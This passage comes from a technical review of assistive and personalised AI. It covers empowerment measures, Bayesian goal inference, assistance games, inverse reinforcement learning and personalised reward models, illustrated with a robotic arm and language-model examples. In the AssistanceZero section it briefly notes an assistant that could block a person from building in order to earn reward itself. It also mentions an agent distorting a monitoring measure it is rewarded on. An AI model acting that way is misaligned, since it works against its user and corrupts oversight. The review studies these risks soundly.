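The two experiments also used very different thresholds. In simulation, η was 0.32, so the assistant learned to suggest a continuation only if its probability was above about 80 per cent. In the human study, η was 4, which lowered the cut-off to about 6 per cent. Ellis and colleagues chose the higher value because people in a pilot study tended to prefer it. They used it for all 18 participants, none of whom had contributed to the training data. But η determines how much the assistant does before handing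 back control, which A and C disagree about, so it may well need a different value for each user.

### Counting another agent's choices

Both ESR and Empower require observations of the person's actions. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) aims to train a helper that learns from observing the state alone. The helper maximises the choice available to another agent, the leader, with choice defined in three ways. Discrete choice is the number of states the leader can reach in n steps. Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps. Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action.

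Discrete choice requires counting reachable states, so it fails in large environments. Entropic choice can be estimated from samples, but it equals mutual information only if the world is deterministic. If C's joystick sends the cup the wrong way half the time, the cup's position has an entropy of 1 bit and she controls none of it, yet the helper would earn the maximum reward under entropic choice. The calculation also has to hold the helper's own actions fixed, since otherwise the helper could earn reward by moving at random.

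Immediate choice requires the least computation. It assumes that every action leads to a different next state, and it rewards the helper only for the leader's unpredictability. The arm that empties C's cup would get the highest possible score.

In one test, a leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. Across three kinds of environment, helpers trained to maximise the leader's choice did about as well as helpers trained on the leader's own reward, and sometimes better. The leaders were all trained programs. Franzmeyer and colleagues also describe cases in which maximising choice led to poor help. Their theoretical argument resembles the assumption of evenly spread rewards. For most possible reward functions, an optimal agent prefers to keep more options open, but a particular person's reward function may be an exception.

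### Making commands easier to read

A machine controlled through muscle signals, eye movements or gestures may not even be able to interpret the user's commands. In *First Contact* (2022), Reddy, Levine and Dragan, who had also built the copilot that learned from players' feedback, trained the interface that translates a command x into an action. The interface's reward is the mutual information between the command and the resulting change from state s to state s′.

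They explain the reward with a keyboard. If someone shuffles the keys, each key still types exactly one character, so the typist has as much influence over the text as before. A measure of influence alone therefore can't tell a normal keyboard from a shuffled one. The extra assumption in *First Contact* is that people give noisier commands through an unintuitive interface. The reward adds a second term, the information that the state gives about the command, which is lower when commands are noisy:

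I(s; x) + I(x; s′ | s) = H(x) − H(x | s, s′)

The noise H(x | s) cancels because it is subtracted in the first term and added in the second. On any keyboard where each key types one character, we can tell from the text which key the typist pressed, so H(x | s, s′) is zero and the reward is H(x), the overall variety of keypresses. A confused typist who hits keys at random would score at least as well as a fluent one. The formula therefore doesn't work as intended in the keyboard example, although it can still favour clearer interfaces when several commands have the same effect.

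The reward in *First Contact* handles predictable users better than effective empowerment does. Suppose the cup is equally often on user C's left and on her right, and she always pushes toward it. Once we know where the cup is, her push has no entropy, so her effective empowerment is zero. The *First Contact* reward is 1 bit, because her commands vary with the cup's position.

The measure was moderately useful in practice. Reddy and colleagues applied it to 540,000 recorded examples of people typing, controlling simulated robots and playing games. The average rank correlation between an interface's score and people's success with it was 0.43, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In each of the five domains, people did best with the highest-scoring interface. Twelve people then used a mouse with altered controls while the interface learned from scratch. In under 30 minutes, they could reach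 targets faster with it than with a random interface, although that is a weak baseline.

### Control over the wrong outcomes

As the shuffled keyboard illustrates, all these information measures show whether actions or goals lead to different outcomes, but not whether those outcomes are the right ones. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe an interface that gives people with two possible goals what they want 90 per cent of the time. An observer of the outcomes learns 0.9 bits about which goal the person had. If the interface swaps the two results, so that each person gets what the other one wanted, the observer still learns 0.9 bits, but nobody reaches their goal. People would probably adapt to swapped controls on a joystick, but not to an assistant whose help they can't redirect.

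*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* avoids this with a measure based on how likely a person would be to reach each possible goal if they pursued it. The measure raises each probability to a power ζ greater than 1, adds the results and takes the base-2 logarithm. With ζ = 2, two goals that a person can always reach score 1 bit, while four goals that they can reach half the time score 0 bits, so the measure favours dependable options. The useless switches and the swapped interface both get the lowest possible score.

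To compute this measure, the agent needs a list of possible goals and a model of how the person would pursue each one. The result depends heavily on which goals are on the list. If every setting of the seven switches counts as a goal, the switches look valuable again.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 50,000 random situations, in groups of 50, to check how often the measures agree. In 57.8 per cent of the groups, the same situation scored highest on both classic empowerment and the information that outcomes give about goals. The test conditions favoured agreement, because every outcome was somebody's goal and no controls were swapped.

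Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also propose a check that a designer could run on an assistant already in use. It needs two numbers from the logs: the share of episodes in which people reach the goal they were pursuing, and the average number of goals that an episode satisfies, intended or not. With four goals, a 90 per cent success rate and an average of one goal satisfied per episode, outcomes must carry at least 1.37 of a possible 2 bits of information about what people wanted. An assistant that always delivered one of the wrong goals would still score 0.42 bits, so the designer must also look at the success rate. They recommend the check for monitoring but advise against training on it, since an agent rewarded on its own measurement can raise its reward by distorting that measurement. The check also requires a record of which goal each person was pursuing, which a log of joystick movements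 doesn't contain.

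## Inferring what the present user wants

Even a robotic arm that gives C full control over her surroundings must estimate what she wants now to choose between bringing her cup and bringing her phone. It usually has to make that estimate while it is already helping her.

### Updating on each push of the joystick

Bayesian goal inference starts with a list of candidate goals, a probability for each, and a model of how people act when they pursue each one. After each user action, the agent multiplies each goal's probability by the chance that someone pursuing that goal would take that action, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

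Suppose the cup is on C's left and the phone is on her right, and the arm starts with even odds on which she wants. People who want the cup push the joystick left 70 per cent of the time, and people who want the phone do so 30 per cent of the time. C pushes left twice. Multiplying the starting odds by the probability of each push gives 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.245 for the cup and 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.045 for the phone. The probability that she wants the cup is therefore 0.245 / (0.245 + 0.045), or about 84 per cent. A third push left would raise it to 93 per cent.

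This calculation treats the two pushes as separate pieces of evidence. If a single tremor caused both, the arm has counted the same evidence twice, and the right figure is still 70 per cent.

Keurulainen, Westerlund and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Assist Agents by Observing Them*, measured how much estimating what a user wants improves help. Their helper could open a shortcut in a wall, for a small penalty, to help a simulated walker reach one of four goals. The average return was −5.85 when the wall stayed closed and −4.82 with a helper that looked only at the layout. It rose to −4.59 with the best helpers that had first watched the same walker take a few steps in other layouts, and to −4.48 with a helper that knew the goal. About three quarters of the possible improvement required no knowledge of the individual walker, and watching the walker provided about two thirds of the rest.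 The walkers were programs trained to take the shortest route to one of the same four goals, which made their goals very easy to infer.

### When the true goal is missing

Suppose C wants her glasses, which lie to her right, but the arm's list contains only two cups, both on her left. Someone who wanted the nearer cup would push right 30 per cent of the time, and someone who wanted the farther one 10 per cent of the time. C pushes right three times. The probability of this is 0.027 if she wants the nearer cup and 0.001 if she wants the farther one, so the arm gives the nearer cup a probability of about 96 per cent.

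Neither cup explains what she did. If she had chosen each direction by coin toss, three pushes to the right would have had a probability of 0.125, which is higher than under either cup. But Bayes' rule only compares the goals on the list, and the rescaling discards the evidence that they all fit badly. Two more pushes to the right would raise the arm's confidence above 99 per cent. This is how Du and colleagues' assistant could end up putting a block on a goal missing from its list.

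A designer can add an entry for "none of these", under which C is equally likely to push either way. If that entry starts at 10 per cent and the cups share the rest, three pushes to the right raise it to 50 per cent and a fourth raises it to 63 per cent. The arm can then stop and ask. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* similarly notes that a robot would typically choose not to act after behaviour that is very improbable under every goal. But a user with a bad tremor who does want the nearer cup could trigger the same response.

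### A game with one reward and two players

So far, C has pushed only to reach her goal, and her pushes have been clues to what it is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the person as a second player who can also choose actions to inform the robot. Both players in this assistance game receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H and a_R are their actions and θ is a parameter that only the human observes. Both know the prior probability of each value of θ, and each sees the other's actions. The robot always aims to raise the human's reward, so if it learns that someone wants coffee, it should bring them coffee rather than try to get coffee for itself.

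The arm needs no separate reward terms for asking or waiting, because both follow from this aim. Suppose the right object is worth 10 to C, the wrong one is worth 0, and asking her a question reduces the total by 1. When the probability that she wants the cup is 84 per cent, delivering it is worth about 8.4 on average and asking is worth 9. The arm can also wait for one more push, deliver the cup if the push points left again, and ask if it doesn't. That plan is worth 9.17 minus any loss from the delay, so waiting is best if that loss is less than 0.17. After a third push to the left, delivering is worth 9.3, so the arm has no reason to ask.

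Deferring to the user works in the same way. Suppose people press stop 2 per cent of the time when the arm is fetching the right object and 90 per cent of the time when it is fetching the wrong one. If C presses stop on the way to the cup, the cup's probability falls from 84 per cent to about 11, and the arm should stop because she has information it lacks. If the arm had started out certain of what she wanted, pressing stop would not have changed its probabilities. The button is also less useful when the list is wrong. In the example with the glasses, the farther cup is still the most probable object after she presses stop, at about 62 per cent.

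The person may do better by giving up a little reward to show the robot what they want. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so a person working alone would make two staples. A robot that assumes people act as if they were working alone would respond with 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead gives up 0.02 by making one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

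They also tested this on a simulated navigation task with 500 random rewards. Demonstrations chosen to inform the robot led to better results than those chosen only to earn reward. The informative demonstrations worked best when the robot expected a moderate amount of error from the demonstrator. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, and one that expects perfection can't distinguish between the many rewards for which the same path is best.

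*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that assistance games allow for uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but assume that the person has one. If some values can't be weighed on a common scale, there may be no true θ to find. This hardly matters for fetching a cup, but it could matter a good deal for an agent that has to weigh C's independence against her safety.

### Reading an action as a message

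Even if a robot has an accurate model of how people act alone, its user may be unable to correct it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* shows this with an example in which a person and then a robot each add one block to a tower of two. The target shape is either a square, which needs both new blocks at the side, or an L, which needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

Someone who wants the square must place their block at the side, while someone who wants the L and ignores the robot does so half the time. If the robot initially gives the square a probability of b, seeing a block at the side can raise that to at most 2b / (1 + b), however rational the robot assumes the person to be. With b at 0.2, the limit is 0.33, so the robot still favours the L and puts its own block on top. If the person starts on top, the robot adds a block at the side. Either way they build the L, and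 a person who wants the square cannot prevent it.

The paper's solution is for the robot to assume that the person anticipates how it will interpret the move. A person who wants the L does better to start on top, because a block at the side is ambiguous. So when the person places a block at the side, the robot's probability for the square approaches 1.

This only works if users follow the same reasoning. Suppose 20 per cent of people want the square, and those who want the L still choose at random. A robot that interprets moves as messages then builds the right shape 60 per cent of the time, while a literal robot that always builds the L is right 80 per cent of the time. Interpreting moves as messages does better only if more than three quarters of the people who want the L start on top. The paper acknowledges the concern about wrong assumptions, but argues that a robot that interprets moves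 this way at least responds more to what people do. It tested the method by calculation, without human participants.

### Helping people build houses

For years, researchers could solve only very small assistance games. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) exponentially reduced the computation needed for exact solutions, but studies before *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) still typically used about ten possible rewards or fewer. *AssistanceZero* used a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In it, a person and an assistant build a house from a plan that only the person can see. Both gain 1 point for each block that either correctly places or removes, and both lose 1 point for each mistake.

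PPO, a standard learning algorithm, failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's placements were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own placements helped a little, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because an assistant could earn more reward by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

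Their own algorithm uses a neural network to estimate which type of block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search procedure then uses those predictions to compare possible actions. In tests with a simulated person, they compared the algorithm with an assistant that predicted how people build and acted when confident, much like autocomplete, and with a version of that assistant fine-tuned to imitate an expert human helper.

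| Assistant | Actions by the simulated person | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts what people build | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates a human helper | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

The model of the person used in training strongly affected how much the assistant helped. Assistants trained with simulated people who built almost optimally helped least. The chosen model combined planning with imitation of five real people, recorded over 18 building sessions, and built at roughly the speed of real players.

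Sixteen people then each built one house several times, alone and with different helpers. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and an expert human's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When someone removed a block or two from a wall that was too high, AssistanceZero often removed the rest of the extra blocks.

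This is good evidence that an agent can infer a detailed goal from actions when the possible goals have a lot of structure. But each participant had a fixed plan to copy, and the reward counted only blocks. The score could not have reflected the preference of someone like C, who might want to build the roof herself. Laidlaw and colleagues also hope their method can replace full training on human preferences for language models, but they didn't compare the two.

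*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms guaranteed to let a human and an assistant each learn a near-optimal policy over repeated interactions. The assistant's policy maps each human action directly to a response, so the task is much simpler than building a house together.

### What behaviour cannot reveal

All these methods assume something about how people make mistakes. Inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the reward that a person's behaviour maximises, usually assumes that the person acts optimally or with random errors. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone can't justify any such assumption.

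They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, the rule that turns the reward into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). Suppose C lifts her cup and always spills a little. Each of these explanations predicts her movements exactly:

- She wants to keep the water in the cup, but her grip is weak.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, including the spilling, and plans perfectly.
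- She wants the opposite of everything she does, and always chooses the worst possible action.
- She wants nothing, and would move this way whatever the reward.

The explanations all predict the same future behaviour from the user, so watching her for longer doesn't help. Some other ambiguities in IRL are less serious. Doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged, and watching a person who acts optimally in enough different situations can distinguish rewards that look the same in a single situation.

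Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Once we have described C's behaviour, the last three explanations take only a few more words, while the first needs an account of both her aims and her grip. We can also reverse the signs in any explanation, so that she badly pursues the opposite aim, without making it much more complicated. (Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of a computer program, so the result depends on choosing a reasonable programming language, and nobody has settled what counts as one.)

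The agent therefore needs what they call normative assumptions, which come from outside the data. The noisily rational model makes one by taking β to be positive, which means that people choose better actions more often than worse ones. This rules out a person who always does the opposite of what she wants, which seems safe enough. The model also assumes that errors are random, which fits C poorly, because C's weak grip produces the same error every time.

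### Judging people by what they could have done

Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, consider a person who steers a robot arm with a joystick to teach it to carry coffee. Because of the person's limitations, their best attempt spills 75 per cent of the coffee. A robot that assumes everyone could have carried the cup perfectly will infer that this person likes spilling coffee.

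For example, suppose the robot considers five outcomes, with 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the coffee spilled. The person either gains or loses one point of reward for a full spill, and proportionally less for a smaller one. If the robot initially considers both preferences equally likely and β = 4, one demonstration with 75 per cent spilled raises the probability that the person wants to spill to 88 per cent. Three such demonstrations raise it to 99.8 per cent, so repeating the demonstration strengthens the robot's mistaken belief.

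The result changes if the robot uses the person's choice set, the motions that this person could have produced. If they could only spill 75 or 100 per cent of the coffee, the probability that they want to keep it in the cup is 73 per cent after one demonstration and 95 per cent after three.

The robot doesn't know the choice set, so Jonnavittula and Losey ask whether it is safer to overestimate or underestimate what the person can do. They prove that, if the person is perfectly rational, a robot that overestimates their abilities can become certain of the wrong reward, while one that underestimates them at worst learns nothing. Waiting for the person to reveal their limits takes too long. For example, if a user can either tilt a cup or turn it right over, and β is 5, the chance that the robot has seen the cup turned over after 50 demonstrations is at most 29 per cent. Jonnavittula and Losey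 therefore have the robot generate alternatives by adding noise to the person's own motion or simplifying it. They report that robots using this method inferred people's aims better in simulations and a user study.

Underestimating users' abilities can make it harder to infer what skilled users want. If B deliberately tilts the cup a little to sip from it, and the arm compares her motion only with clumsier ones, it may be unable to tell whether she wants a slight tilt or a level cup. Choice sets are also a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, because the designer has decided that the user's limitations are the more sensible explanation for the spill.

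### Asking for comparisons and rankings

Some people can't give even a poor demonstration. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) gives the example of people with paralysis who use a lower-body exoskeleton and can't show it how to walk. They can still say which of two gaits they prefer, but a comparison carries little information, at most 1 bit. A ranking of three motions has six possible orders and carries at most 2.58 bits.

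The usual solution is to choose the questions whose answers should reduce the robot's uncertainty most. Dennler and colleagues point out that the motions a robot offers this way don't appear to reflect the user's preferences, even after repeated rankings. In simulation, the average reward of the motions this method offered stayed at about zero through 30 rankings.

They compared it with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that offers motions close to the ones the user has ranked highly. The offered motions improve over time but are often too similar to tell apart. Their method, CMA-ES-IG, also samples motions near the highly ranked ones, but then picks those that differ clearly from each other. Fourteen people aged 19 to 32 used each method for five minutes at a time to teach a robot arm to hand over objects and a small robot to express emotions.

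| How the robot chose motions to rank | Ease of use (0–8) | Robot seemed to adapt (0–8) | Overall preference (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most informative | 5.13 | 4.48 | 0.63 |
| Close to the user's favourites | 4.87 | 4.69 | 0.89 |
| CMA-ES-IG | 5.50 | 5.18 | 1.48 |

People clearly preferred CMA-ES-IG overall, but they didn't find it significantly easier to use than asking the most informative questions. The study measured how teaching felt, not how accurately the robot learned each person's reward. In simulations with eight features, asking the most informative questions gave slightly better estimates than CMA-ES-IG. With 32 features, CMA-ES-IG was more accurate, scoring 0.52 against 0.37 on a measure where 1 is perfect.

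Each handover lasted nine seconds, so watching three took 27 seconds, and participants could rank new motions at most 11 times in five minutes. They also had to drag boxes around a screen. The people with paralysis in Shankar and colleagues' study, who ran out of time for most of their comparisons, would probably find this hard.

### What each method demands of the user

| Evidence | What the user has to do | What the designer has to supply |
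|---|---|---|
| Everyday commands | Operate the machine as usual | Candidate goals and a model of how people act |
| Commands as messages | Anticipate how the robot will interpret them | A model of how people teach |
| Demonstrations | Perform the whole task well | A model of people's errors |
| Demonstrations with a choice set | Perform the task as well as they can | An estimate of what else they could have done |
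| Comparisons and rankings | Watch, remember and judge several motions | Features that cover what people care about |
| Direct questions | Understand and answer | A list of possible answers |

Learning from everyday commands requires no extra work from the user, but the user has to put up with the agent's early mistakes. Demonstrations provide more information at once, but they are hardest for the people most likely to need an assistive arm. Pressing a button at the end of a trial, as in Reddy and colleagues' experiments, takes less effort than giving a ranking, but it may provide only one bit of information per flight.

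A designer can combine several methods. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) combines three in one algorithm. In its user study, each person gave this algorithm two demonstrations, two corrections and two preferences, while the demonstration-only methods received six demonstrations. A designer could use more preferences for someone who tires quickly.

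### From a short task to a long one

Another way to save effort is to learn a user's preferences on a short task and reuse them on a longer one. Dennler and colleagues cite 2023 work by Nemlekar and others that transfers people's preferences to help them with assembly tasks. Transfer is possible in principle because a linear reward is a list of weights on features such as speed and distance from the face. If the same features matter in both tasks, the agent can use the weights it learned from passing B a cup when it feeds her a meal.

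Weights can only carry over for features that vary in the short task. If the arm practises with an empty cup, it can't learn from B's rankings how much she minds spills. The arm then has to rely on its starting estimate, which could come from other users.

Adding up rewards over a longer task can also change what the weights imply. Suppose the arm learns from short handovers that a completed delivery is worth 10 to B and that each second near her face subtracts 0.05. Four seconds near her face subtract only 0.2, which is small compared with the 10 for the delivery. A long meal might keep the arm near her face for 1,200 seconds, which subtracts 60. If the designer counts the whole meal as one delivery, the arm gets a higher total by not feeding her at all. If each of 40 mouthfuls counts as a delivery, the meal is worth 400 and the arm feeds her. Everything B did in the short handovers is consistent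 with both ways of counting.

B may also want something different by the end of the meal, when she is tired or the food is cold. So the arm can use the weights from the short task as its starting probabilities and keep updating them as she eats.

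## Learning reward models for a population of users

An agent can learn from earlier users' data which differences between behaviours people care about. A few examples from a new user are then enough to estimate how much that person cares about each difference. Almost all the recent work on this concerns language models, because many people have compared pairs of written answers. The same mathematics would apply to robot arms, but there are far fewer comparisons of robot motions.

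### Shared features and personal weights

Most of the designs score an answer y to a prompt x with a sum:

r_u(x, y) = w_u1 φ₁(x, y) + w_u2 φ₂(x, y) + …

The features φ₁, φ₂, … are the same for everyone, and the weights w_u1, w_u2, … are specific to user u. Robots that learn from a person's choices between motions have long used sums like this with hand-designed features, as *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) points out. For language models, a neural network usually learns the features from all users' comparisons, since nobody can list in advance everything that makes one answer better than another.

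Once the features are fixed, a new user's weights are fairly easy to find. Liu and colleagues explain that under the Bradley–Terry model, finding them is logistic regression on the differences between the features of the two answers the user compares. A comparison gives no information about the weight of a feature that has the same value in both answers.

In this example, answers have two features. Formality is 1 for a formal answer and 0 for a casual one, and length is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. Each earlier user had a weight of 2 or −2 on each feature, in the shares shown below. Their average weights are 0.8 for formality and 0.2 for length, so an agent with no information about the new user gives the long, formal answer.

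The newcomer then makes three choices, picking a short casual answer over a short formal one, a long casual one, and a long formal one, in that order. The first choice has a probability of 0.88 if her weight on formality is −2 and 0.12 if it is 2. The second gives the same kind of evidence about her weight on length, and the third gives evidence about both weights together.

| Weights on formality and length | Share of earlier users | Probability after three choices |
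|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 40% | 0.1% |
| 2 and −2 | 30% | 11% |
| −2 and 2 | 15% | 6% |
| −2 and −2 | 15% | 83% |

Her expected weights are now about −1.5 and −1.8, so the agent gives her the short casual answer. Two choices would have been enough to change the answer, but the probability in the last row would have been only 69 per cent. She needed to answer only a few questions because earlier users had supplied the features. According to *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025), a separate reward model for each user typically needs thousands of comparisons.

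### Groups, hidden vectors and mixtures

The simplest design sorts users into groups and trains one reward model for each. It assumes that people fall into a few types whose members agree. But the number of groups can grow quickly. If people could like or dislike each of five features independently, there would be 32 groups, while the sum above needs only five weights per person. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) add in *LoRe* that groups based on demographics or personality can hide differences between their members.

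The most direct test of grouping users is Kim's (2026) *Global Federated Learning strategies for building efficient personalized models*, which compared starting points for personal reward models that users' own devices would then fine-tune. The options included a single model trained on everyone and separate models for three, four or five clusters of users. After enough fine-tuning, the single model consistently predicted people's preferences best on both a real and a synthetic dataset, probably because each cluster's model learns from only part of the data. The result is evidence against clusters as a starting point but not against personalisation, since every user still ended up with their own model.

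A second design replaces the group with a hidden vector, a list of numbers that describes the user. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes Variational Preference Learning (VPL), in which one network turns a user's past choices into this vector and another takes the vector and an answer and returns a reward. Training adds noise to the vector so that the second network learns sensible rewards for users who fall between the ones it has seen. The design is flexible because the rewards don't have to be a weighted sum, but it has to infer each user's vector from a few choices. Lee and colleagues warn that with little data per person, the vector can stop depending on the choices, and then everyone gets the same reward function.

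PAL, a related method by Chen and others, places users and answers in one space and ranks answers by how close they are to the user's ideal point, which is a mixture of a few prototypes. PAL therefore assumes that an answer can be either too formal or not formal enough for a user, whereas under a weighted sum more formality is always better or always worse.

LoRe (Bose and colleagues) and PReF (Shenfeld and colleagues) model each user's reward directly as a weighted sum of base rewards. Both learn a small set of base rewards from many users, freeze them, and fit only the weights for a new user. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) also uses reward features shared across people. These methods assume that everyone's preferences are a mixture of the same few components.

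LoRe restricts the weights to positive numbers that add up to 1, so it could not represent the newcomer in the example, who has two negative weights, unless the base rewards included one for casual answers and one for short ones. PReF allows negative weights, but many sets of base rewards explain the same choices equally well. For example, we could replace formality and length with their sum and their difference. Someone with weights of 2 and −2 would then have weights of 0 and 2, and every prediction would stay the same. So a designer can't assume that a learned base reward means anything a person would recognise. Lee and colleagues had a language model read sample choices and suggest names for their base rewards, such as "Conversational & Natural".

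PReF also chooses its questions, asking each user to compare the two responses on which its current prediction could be furthest wrong. A language model writes these responses. If the first question compared responses that differed only in formality, the next would be about length. Shenfeld and colleagues report that 10 to 20 answers are enough to find a user's weights. With simulated users, five were enough to beat a standard reward model. In a test with real people, the researchers used ten answers from each person to personalise GPT-4o's responses, and people preferred these to the default ones 67 per cent of the time. A pooled reward might also have beaten the default responses, so the figure doesn't isolate the gain from personalisation.

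### Keeping track of uncertainty

LoRe and PReF give a user who has made three choices weights that look as definite as those of a user who has made 300. VRF, by Lee and colleagues, describes each user by a range of plausible positions instead of one point. Each choice adds an estimate of the user's position, along with a variance, and estimates with lower variance count for more. For example, an estimate of 1 with a variance of 1 and an estimate of 4 with a variance of 2 combine to give 2, with a variance of about 0.67. The user's weight on each base reward then depends on how well the user's range matches that reward's own range.

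VRF's predictions are also closer to 50 per cent when the base rewards conflict. Suppose one base reward scores an answer 3 higher than the alternative and another scores it 1 lower. For a user who weights the two equally, the average difference is 1. The plain Bradley–Terry model then predicts a 73 per cent chance that the user chooses the answer, while VRF predicts 65 per cent.

The correction depends only on how evenly the weights are spread, so a person known to care equally about two things gets the same cautious prediction as a person about whom little is known. These cases differ for an assistive agent, because asking the person about their preferences is worthwhile only in the second.

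Even so, the predicted probabilities were mostly more accurate. On PRISM, the average gap between predicted probabilities and how often people made the choice fell from 8.4 percentage points with a pooled model to 2.7. On another dataset with more training data, the gap rose slightly, from 11.6 to 12.2. An arm that decides whether to ask by comparing probabilities, as in the example of the cup and the phone, could benefit from more accurate probabilities even if it didn't guess the right object more often.

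### Gains over one pooled model

Lee and colleagues ran five personalised methods and a pooled Bradley–Terry model on the same data. The percentages below show how often four of those methods and the pooled model predicted the preferred answer for users who were not in the training data.

| | PersonalLLM | TL;DR | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier users | 1,000 simulated | 20 people | 623 people |
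| Comparisons from each earlier user | 45 | 150 | about 9 |
| New users | 1,000 simulated | 20 people | 623 people |
| Comparisons from each new user | 9 | 50 | about 10 |
| One pooled model | 90.5% | 60.4% | 60.2% |
| Hidden vector (VPL) | 86.9% | 56.7% | 58.8% |
| Ideal point (PAL) | 89.3% | 60.6% | 60.8% |
| Mixed base rewards (LoRe) | 88.6% | 61.0% | 59.7% |
| Mixture with uncertainty (VRF) | 95.1% | 62.4% | 61.6% |

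The three older methods in the table beat the pooled model by at most about half a point, and often did worse. VRF gained 4.6 points with simulated users but only 2.0 and 1.4 with people. Results varied by about half a point to one point between repeated runs, so the small gains with people are not very certain. LoRe did beat the pooled model by 2 points in a version of TL;DR with 100 comparisons from each earlier user.

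The people who ran this comparison also invented the winning method, so the results call for some caution. The older methods' poor results do have independent support, though. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, cites a 2025 study by Rezk and others in which models without personalisation often matched or beat personalised ones.

PersonalLLM should suit the weighted-sum approach, because each simulated user is a weighted mix of ten existing reward models. In the version shown, which is meant to be very diverse, one reward model usually gets nearly all of a user's weight. Yet a model that ignores the user still predicts the preferred answer in nine out of ten test pairs. Each pair consists of a user's best and worst answers out of eight, and the ten reward models apparently mostly agree about those. Harder pairs would leave more room for personalisation to help.

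On the same simulated data, PReF predicted earlier users' choices 94.4 per cent of the time but new users' choices only 81.1 per cent of the time, more than nine points below the pooled model. A developer who tested it only on earlier users would have missed this drop in accuracy.

Larger models didn't help much either. When Lee and colleagues replaced their network of 0.6 billion parameters with one of 8 billion, accuracy on PRISM rose by 0.7 points. Some of the remaining errors must come from people's inconsistency, which no reward model can predict.

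### Adapting from examples in the prompt

A language model can often learn a task from examples in its prompt. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) apply this to preferences in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*. Their model reads some of a person's past choices and predicts the next one, with no change to its parameters. Developers don't have to define groups of users beforehand or retrain the model when a new kind of user appears.

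They prove that a simple model of this kind can make lasting errors, even with unlimited examples, if it sees only which answer people chose. The model they analyse averages the choices and then applies one fixed linear step, but averaging understates strong preferences. For example, suppose a user has a weight of 4 on formality and 2 on length, and compares answers that differ by one point on one feature at a time. If each choice counts as +1 when she picks the more formal answer and −1 when she doesn't, her average approaches 0.96. The equivalent average for length approaches 0.76. Her weight on formality is twice her weight on length, but her average for formality is only about 1.3 times as large.

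That can make the model predict the wrong choice. An answer that is one point more formal and 1.5 points shorter gains 4 for her and loses 3, so she prefers it. If the model's fixed step treats both features alike, it calculates a gain of 0.96 and a loss of 1.14, and predicts that she will turn the answer down.

Sun and colleagues correct the bias by adding people's response times as evidence of how strongly they feel. They conclude that choices alone are insufficient even for expressive models, but their proof covers only a network with a single simplified layer. Logistic regression on the same choices would recover the user's weights, given enough varied comparisons, so the choices do contain the information that the simple model does not recover. A designer may therefore not need response times, which can mislead when a user has a tremor.

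### How varied the earlier users must be

All the designs that share features depend on whose data the features were learned from. According to Kang, sharing works if, for every error in the learned features that would change somebody's best answer, some users weigh the features so that their choices expose the error. This condition is met when the users' weights together cover every direction in which the features can vary.

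Suppose every earlier user cares equally about formality and length. One has weights of 1 and 1, and another has weights of 3 and 3. Their choices depend only on the sum of the two features, so a network can predict all of them from a single score, formality plus length. That score can't distinguish a short formal answer from a long casual one, because both score 1.

Suppose a new user has weights of 2 and −2. The short formal answer is worth 2 to her and the long casual one −2, but the frozen features are identical for both, so the agent can't learn her weights however many questions she answers. Including one earlier user with weights of 1 and −1 would have prevented this, but adding a hundred more with equal weights would not. The missing distinction would do no harm if all the available answers were the same length, which is why the condition covers only differences that affect decisions.

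Kang argues that the condition is necessary and sufficient for fast learning. When it holds, an agent that acts on its current best estimate loses a limited amount of reward in total, however long it runs. For any learner in a broad class, the loss grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds when the condition fails. Kang assumes in the proofs that each user's best answer is clearly better than the second best.

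The proofs also assume a fixed, finite set of users, so they don't cover the newcomer in the example. The earlier users in the example lose nothing, since only the sum matters to them. It is therefore unclear how often the condition could fail under the proofs' assumptions, and Kang's guarantee for data collected in advance doesn't list the condition as an assumption. The practical lesson about newcomers still seems sound, and it agrees with older results on transferring what a model has learned from one set of tasks to another.

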